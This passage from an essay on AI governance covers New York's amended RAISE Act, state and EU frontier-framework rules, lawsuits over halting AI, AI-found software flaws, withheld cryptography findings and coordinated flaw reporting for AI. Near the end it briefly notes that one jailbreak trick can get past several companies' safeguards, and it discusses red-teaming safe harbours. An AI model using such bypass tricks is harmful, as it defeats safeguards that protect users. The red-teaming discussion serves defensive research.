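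The governor signed a replacement on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not ban unreasonably risky deployment or provide for injunctions against developers. Breaking its safety rules carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It replaces the term "safety and security protocol" with California's term, "frontier AI framework". The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the change brought the two states' laws closer together and might make it easier for large developers to comply with both.

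New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a state office can add reporting rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

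The legislature left the title unchanged throughout, keeping "Responsible" while removing the rule that most obviously justified the word, much as in Stevenson's persuasive definitions. Both versions also preserve a developer's right to argue that somebody else "may be responsible" for the harm.

### How far the practice went, and how far the word

| Text | Name for the practice | What it asks for | Can it make a developer stop? |
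|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | "Responsible capability scaling" | Nothing compulsory | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | "Safety framework" | A published framework and a promise to stop in extreme cases | No, the promise is voluntary |
| EU code, 2025 | "Safety and Security Framework" | A framework that the AI Office sees in full | Not by itself, but under the AI Act the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal from the European market |
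| California, 2025 | "Frontier AI framework" | A published framework that the developer must follow | No, only fines |
| New York, 2025 version | "Safety and security protocol" | A protocol, safeguards and no unreasonably risky deployment | Yes, through a court |
| New York, 2026 version | "Frontier AI framework" | Much the same as California | No, only fines |

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Both state legislatures declared, in almost identical words, that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks "as an industry best practice". Within about two years of Anthropic's first policy, California had made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

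Governments took up the practice much more readily than the word "responsible". The word was part of the practice's name in Britain, appeared only as an adverb in Seoul, and is in the title of New York's law. None of the laws requires a "responsible scaling policy". Even Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, which Williams and Freund identify as its Frontier Compliance Framework. If regulators hold the company to that framework, breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy probably wouldn't be a violation in itself.

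New York also comes closest to a fair test of whether the word "responsible" weakened policy. Under the same title, the legislature wrote a ban on dangerous deployments one year and removed it the next, so the title can't explain the difference. California and the EU both dropped the word, but only the EU gained a power to stop anyone. These few texts can't rule out a small effect, but they show no sign that the label determined how strict the laws were.

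### A workable draft or a low starting point

These laws support Christiano's view that voluntary policies would help regulators, because legislators could require a kind of document that companies already knew how to write. The laws also fix some weaknesses of voluntary policies. In 2023, a company that broke its policy risked only embarrassment. A California developer that makes a material change to its framework must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies, or retaliate against employees who assess these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities.

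Critics can reply that the state is enforcing rules the company wrote for itself. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons until it has strong filters. If it releases such a model before the filters are ready, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this group. The developer could also rewrite the rule first and publish its reasons, in which case it would apparently not break any rule. A rival with a vaguer framework could release a similar model without rewriting anything.

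The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Habryka had expected this of any policy that people treat as binding, and California has now added a fine. The European code handles this problem somewhat better, because the AI Office reads the whole framework and signatories must keep it at or above the state of the art.

The critics were right that the two American laws would end up close to what companies had already volunteered, but less accurate about how this would happen. Legislators did consider stronger rules and passed them in both states, but the governor vetoed them in one and an amendment weakened them in the other. The existing frameworks may have made the weaker laws look sufficient. That effect would come from the practice, though, and would probably have been the same if Anthropic had called its document a safety policy.

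### Proposals to stop

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would enact the option that the label supposedly excluded. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026) objected that the bill would cover systems people already use. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

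On 12 November 2026, the consumer rights group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. SB 53 would have been little use to them because only the attorney general can seek its penalties, which don't include a halt to development.

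Companies face a different legal risk if they try to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

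The subscribers have only made an allegation, and public statements in favour of slowing down are weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a signed agreement. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against such talks, whatever anyone calls them. That matters more since Anthropic's 2026 rewrite made some of its strongest safeguards depend on what competitors do. A law requiring every developer to stop would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another.

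## Flaws found by AI and findings withheld in 2026

The disclosure rules of the 2000s were written mostly for cases where a skilled researcher finds a flaw after a good deal of work and the vendor has paid staff to fix it. AI tools now find flaws in bulk. Volunteers maintain much of the code these tools search, although large companies build products on it.

FFmpeg, a free program for decoding and converting audio and video, is one such project. Chrome, Firefox and YouTube use it. In early August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found about 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including some in FFmpeg. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Google's public tracker later showed reports sent to FFmpeg in mid-August and September. Most were low or medium severity, and none included a patch.

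One report caused most of the dispute between FFmpeg's maintainers and Google. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw was in code for a format used by Rebel Assault II, a 1995 video game, and affected the game's first 10 to 20 frames. The maintainers fixed it but called the report "CVE slop" (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). According to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*, they asked Google to fund the project or stop sending bugs.

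The workload was real, but most of it probably didn't come from Big Sleep. In *fuzzer and security issues*, a message to the project's mailing list, a maintainer named Michael counted 57 open issues from OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service whose reports aren't written by an AI agent. Seventeen were security vulnerabilities, and several of those already had fixes. He wrote that new issues were arriving faster, that some reports were now entirely AI-generated, and that the constant stream was one reason version 8.0 was late.

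### What a rich finder owes an unpaid fixer

Google can say that the flaw existed before Big Sleep found it, and that attackers will soon have similar tools. The game's age is also a weaker objection than it sounds, because an attacker can send a file made to trigger the old code to any program that opens every video it receives, even if nobody plays the game. A patch from Google would have saved the maintainers some work, though they would still have had to check it.

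The deadline is harder to defend, because Project Zero's main argument for deadlines is that they make vendors faster, and its evidence comes largely from companies that can hire engineers or reassign them. Volunteers can only work faster by giving up more of their free time. The open-source policy expert Mark Atwood urged Amazon's cloud business and other big users to stop treating FFmpeg like a conventional vendor, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*. Many of those companies depend on FFmpeg but have resisted paying for it.

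If an AI tool reports 20 flaws to a project on the same day and its volunteers can fix two a week, they finish on day 70, within a 90-day limit. At the same pace, four flaws would become public without a patch under the 60-day limit that Project Zero plans for February 2027, and 12 would under the 30-day limit planned for 2028.

Google also justifies deadlines by arguing that users should know about a flaw so that they can protect themselves. This argument applies to FFmpeg as much as to Microsoft, because it doesn't depend on the vendor's budget. But it is a reason to tell users, and doesn't explain why volunteers should do all the repairs. Google distributes FFmpeg's code inside Chrome, which makes it a vendor to Chrome's users as well as the finder, so it has good reason to write the patch itself when a flaw affects its own products. When the flaw is in an obscure game format that those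 products may not use, the better argument for Google writing the patch is that it chose to look for flaws and knows more about this one than anyone else.

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling for a surge in AI-powered defence. They warned of a narrow "defenders' window" before attacks become more sophisticated, as Otto (2026) reported in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*. Finding flaws faster helps defenders during that window only if someone fixes them.

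### Who gets the strongest tools first

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users because it was so good at finding software flaws. The argument for this, as for private disclosure, is that defenders who get access first can fix some of the flaws before attackers find them.

Limiting access to Mythos disadvantages defenders who aren't selected. Elias Levy's 2001 complaint about an "information cartel" applies here on a larger scale, because members of Microsoft's group would have learned about particular flaws, while someone with access to Mythos can keep finding new ones.

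Safety reasons for restricting access can coincide with commercial ones. Calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that it is very good, which helps a company attract investors. Restriction also makes it harder for rivals to study the model and makes access a privilege that customers may pay for. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing while assuring governments that their models were safe.

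OpenAI had just said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It planned to release Astra widely but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. This forgoes less revenue than withholding the whole model and lets ordinary users use the rest of it. But if the safeguards fail, other people could also use the restricted abilities, a risk a company avoids by not releasing the model.

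When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, Crootof used the term "pretext problem" for the possibility that a safety reason hides a commercial motive. A commercial motive doesn't make the safety reason false, and Anthropic could have earned money sooner by selling Mythos to everyone. Who gets access is better evidence of a company's motives than what it says about them. The safety reason looks stronger if unpaid maintainers of widely used software get access alongside large customers than if access depends on sales.

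### From publishing to withholding

Anthropic did publish some of what Mythos found. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), dated 28 July, described two attacks on methods for protecting data. One significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or program came from its claimed sender. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

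The findings Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December were different because they concerned cryptography that people rely on now. Many secure connections begin with two computers agreeing on a secret key over a line that others can read. The safety of these connections depends on a mathematical problem that is easy to create but extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a shortcut, every product that uses the method becomes less secure at once, however carefully its programmers wrote it.

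The companies had been talking privately to the US government since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and a federal AI standards centre that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. Officials asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it.

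On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA said in its press release, quoted in Schneier (2026), *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, that AI companies had come forward "to responsibly disclose recent discoveries" affecting some systems in use. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

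Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses had always existed, didn't affect the new US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They also brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

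### Compared with coordinated disclosure

| Step | A software flaw under coordinated disclosure | The cryptography findings, as of 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first? | The vendor, or a coordinator | The US government |
| Who can fix it? | The vendor | Everyone who runs an affected system, with help from their suppliers |
| Is there a fix? | The vendor writes a patch | Yes, the post-quantum standards, but many systems don't use them yet |
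| What does the public learn before then? | Often nothing; Project Zero has named the vendor, product and deadline | That some cryptography in use is weaker than people thought |
| When do the details come out? | On a date the parties agree, or after a fixed period | Nobody has announced a date |
| Who decides? | The finder and the vendor | The companies, in close consultation with the government |

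Some of these differences have good reasons. No single vendor owns the mathematics, so the companies had no obvious equivalent of Microsoft's security department to notify. A fix also existed before the public warning, which was not the case with GPT-2. But replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and most people would be far from finished after 90 days. Even Schneier, who defended publication in 2001, had opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix.

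Without a publication date, though, outsiders can't tell whether the companies will publish when enough systems have moved off the weak methods, when somebody else finds the same attack, or never. The companies could have committed to a condition instead of a date, such as publishing once the main browsers no longer accept those methods.

Replacing the algorithms also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Fast replacement is important because they may copy every message still sent by the old method. The collected messages are also a strong reason to withhold the attack itself, since publishing it would help anyone who has them to read them.

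### Guessing the name

Withholding the algorithms' names worked less well. On 2 December Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). He concluded from the NSA's technical guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a group of common methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

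The guidance told operators to look for methods missing from the NSA's approved lists. Its examples included all elliptic curves except two larger ones, so they covered P-256, one of the most common curves. They didn't include RSA, an older rival method, which the guidance accepted as a stopgap. The NSA had also dropped its usual objection to combining old and new methods, apparently because the combination was already widely available. Valsorda took this as a sign of hurry.

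This was an inference, and the NSA's lists reflected longstanding policy as well as recent news. But Schneier read the passage in much the same way, and then heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system.

A capable attacker could have made the same inference, but many administrators couldn't, and the advice they heard was inconsistent. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. As quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, while Valsorda thought RSA might be adequate for now. An administrator who can replace only half her systems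 this winter needs to know which ones to prioritize.

The vagueness caused other problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the threat was while cryptocurrencies plunged. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) thought the missing details had left room for speculation. The security and privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian feared that panic would lead to rushed upgrades that could take down important systems.

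Naming the affected methods would have shown attackers where to look, which can be a substantial hint when the kind of attack is new, but not how the attack works. After the NSA published guidance that could let an expert guess the affected methods in an afternoon, withholding their names mainly disadvantaged people without that expertise.

### The government as the first to know

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objected most strongly to who was told and who was allowed to speak. By his account, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and those who go public risk being cut off from further information. Most academic cryptographers stayed quiet. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wanted NIST, the agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government.

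The NSA protects American networks, but it also breaks other countries' codes. A vendor usually has little use for a reported flaw except to fix it, whereas an intelligence agency may want to exploit it. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose or keep such flaws, which Soghoian considers biased. He also asked whether the NSA had known about these weaknesses before the companies found them, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

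VandeHei was more favourable, calling the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking" and arguing that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. The NSA's behaviour partly supports him, since an agency that only wanted to exploit the weakness would hardly have urged people to abandon the affected methods. But he also reported that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without disclosing it, which he compared to a secret regulatory regime. Outsiders can't judge whether those decisions were sound.

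The next dispute was over future research. Soghoian, citing Reuters, wrote that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed that any further work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at findings. VandeHei had reported only a request to pause, and wasn't sure that every company had complied. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts argued such controls would harm national security.

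Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Schneier thought that OpenAI's instruction to its researchers to stop this work would help for a few months, until open-source models caught up. A few months could be useful if people spend them replacing weak cryptography, but that is a small part of the years the process takes.

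The two companies have also begun restricting their customers, and said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is sensible protection against criminals, but academics who want to check the companies' claims, or look for the next weakness before an attacker does, may lose access to the best tools.

Everyone involved described their own position as responsible. The NSA used the word to mean telling the government first. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had stressed the need to "move responsibly and quickly". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, called it critical that the companies "act responsibly" and praised cooperation with the government. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, used nearly the same phrase as the NSA when he defended "open research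 and responsible disclosure" against the agency's proposed limits.

### When the AI company is the vendor

AI companies also receive reports about flaws in their own systems. Suppose a security firm gets into an AI company's business systems through a supplier's software, then reports the flaw. The company accuses the firm of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The firm replies that it followed the usual standards for security research.

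Both statements could be true, because a company's rules may forbid something that researchers elsewhere accept. Neither settles whether the company took enough care to avoid harm.

Vendors have good reasons to limit such tests. Customers whose details might be exposed haven't agreed to take part, and a tester can often prove that a flaw gives access without going far into the system. But a company is a poor judge of the whole dispute when it writes the rules, decides whether a tester broke them and has an interest in making the flaw sound minor.

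Many flaws in AI models themselves aren't security holes in the usual sense. A chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, treat one group of people worse than another, or repeat private information from its training data. In a talk titled *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre of MIT contrasted these flaws with ordinary software vulnerabilities, for which Google alone had paid researchers $12 million in a year. For most AI flaws, outside testers had no promise of legal protection, no well-coordinated reporting system and no real prospect of payment, although OpenAI and Anthropic had started some bounties.

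*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed three additions to how AI flaws are reported. Testers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of engagement, so that a company could reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

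The last proposal matters more for AI than for most software. One trick can get past several companies' safeguards, as the attack strings from open models did. If a tester reports such a trick to only one company, the others remain exposed. A coordinator could warn them all, much as CERT/CC does when several vendors use the same faulty code.

Legal protection is the most concrete part of the plan. A developer's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which a tester may need to do. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes a proposed safe harbour in which a company commits to taking no legal action against a researcher if there is no evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. In an earlier open letter, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*) also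 asked for technical protection, because a company can stop a tester's work by closing her account.

A weakness of this test is that the company would be the first to judge its own accusation. In the imagined break-in, it says that the firm violated its rules, so the safe harbour might not apply. Researchers could rely on the promise more safely if an independent body ruled on disputed cases. It would also help if companies didn't write the rules of engagement alone, because a company could otherwise honour the wording of its safe harbour while forbidding every test that might embarrass it.

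Longpre and colleagues also distinguish evaluators by their independence. A company's own staff are first-party evaluators, contractors are second-party, and researchers with no contract are third-party. The distinction matters because Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's first review of its risk report in 2026. Third-party evaluators don't need the company's permission to publish, but they see less of its internal evidence and take more legal risk. A company that allows only first-party and second-party evaluation still controls what outsiders can examine.

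If the scheme works, AI companies will face some of the problems FFmpeg's maintainers faced, because testers can also use AI to write reports, and many will be trivial, duplicated or wrong. A standard form makes reports quicker to sort, but somebody still has to read them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can pay people to do that.
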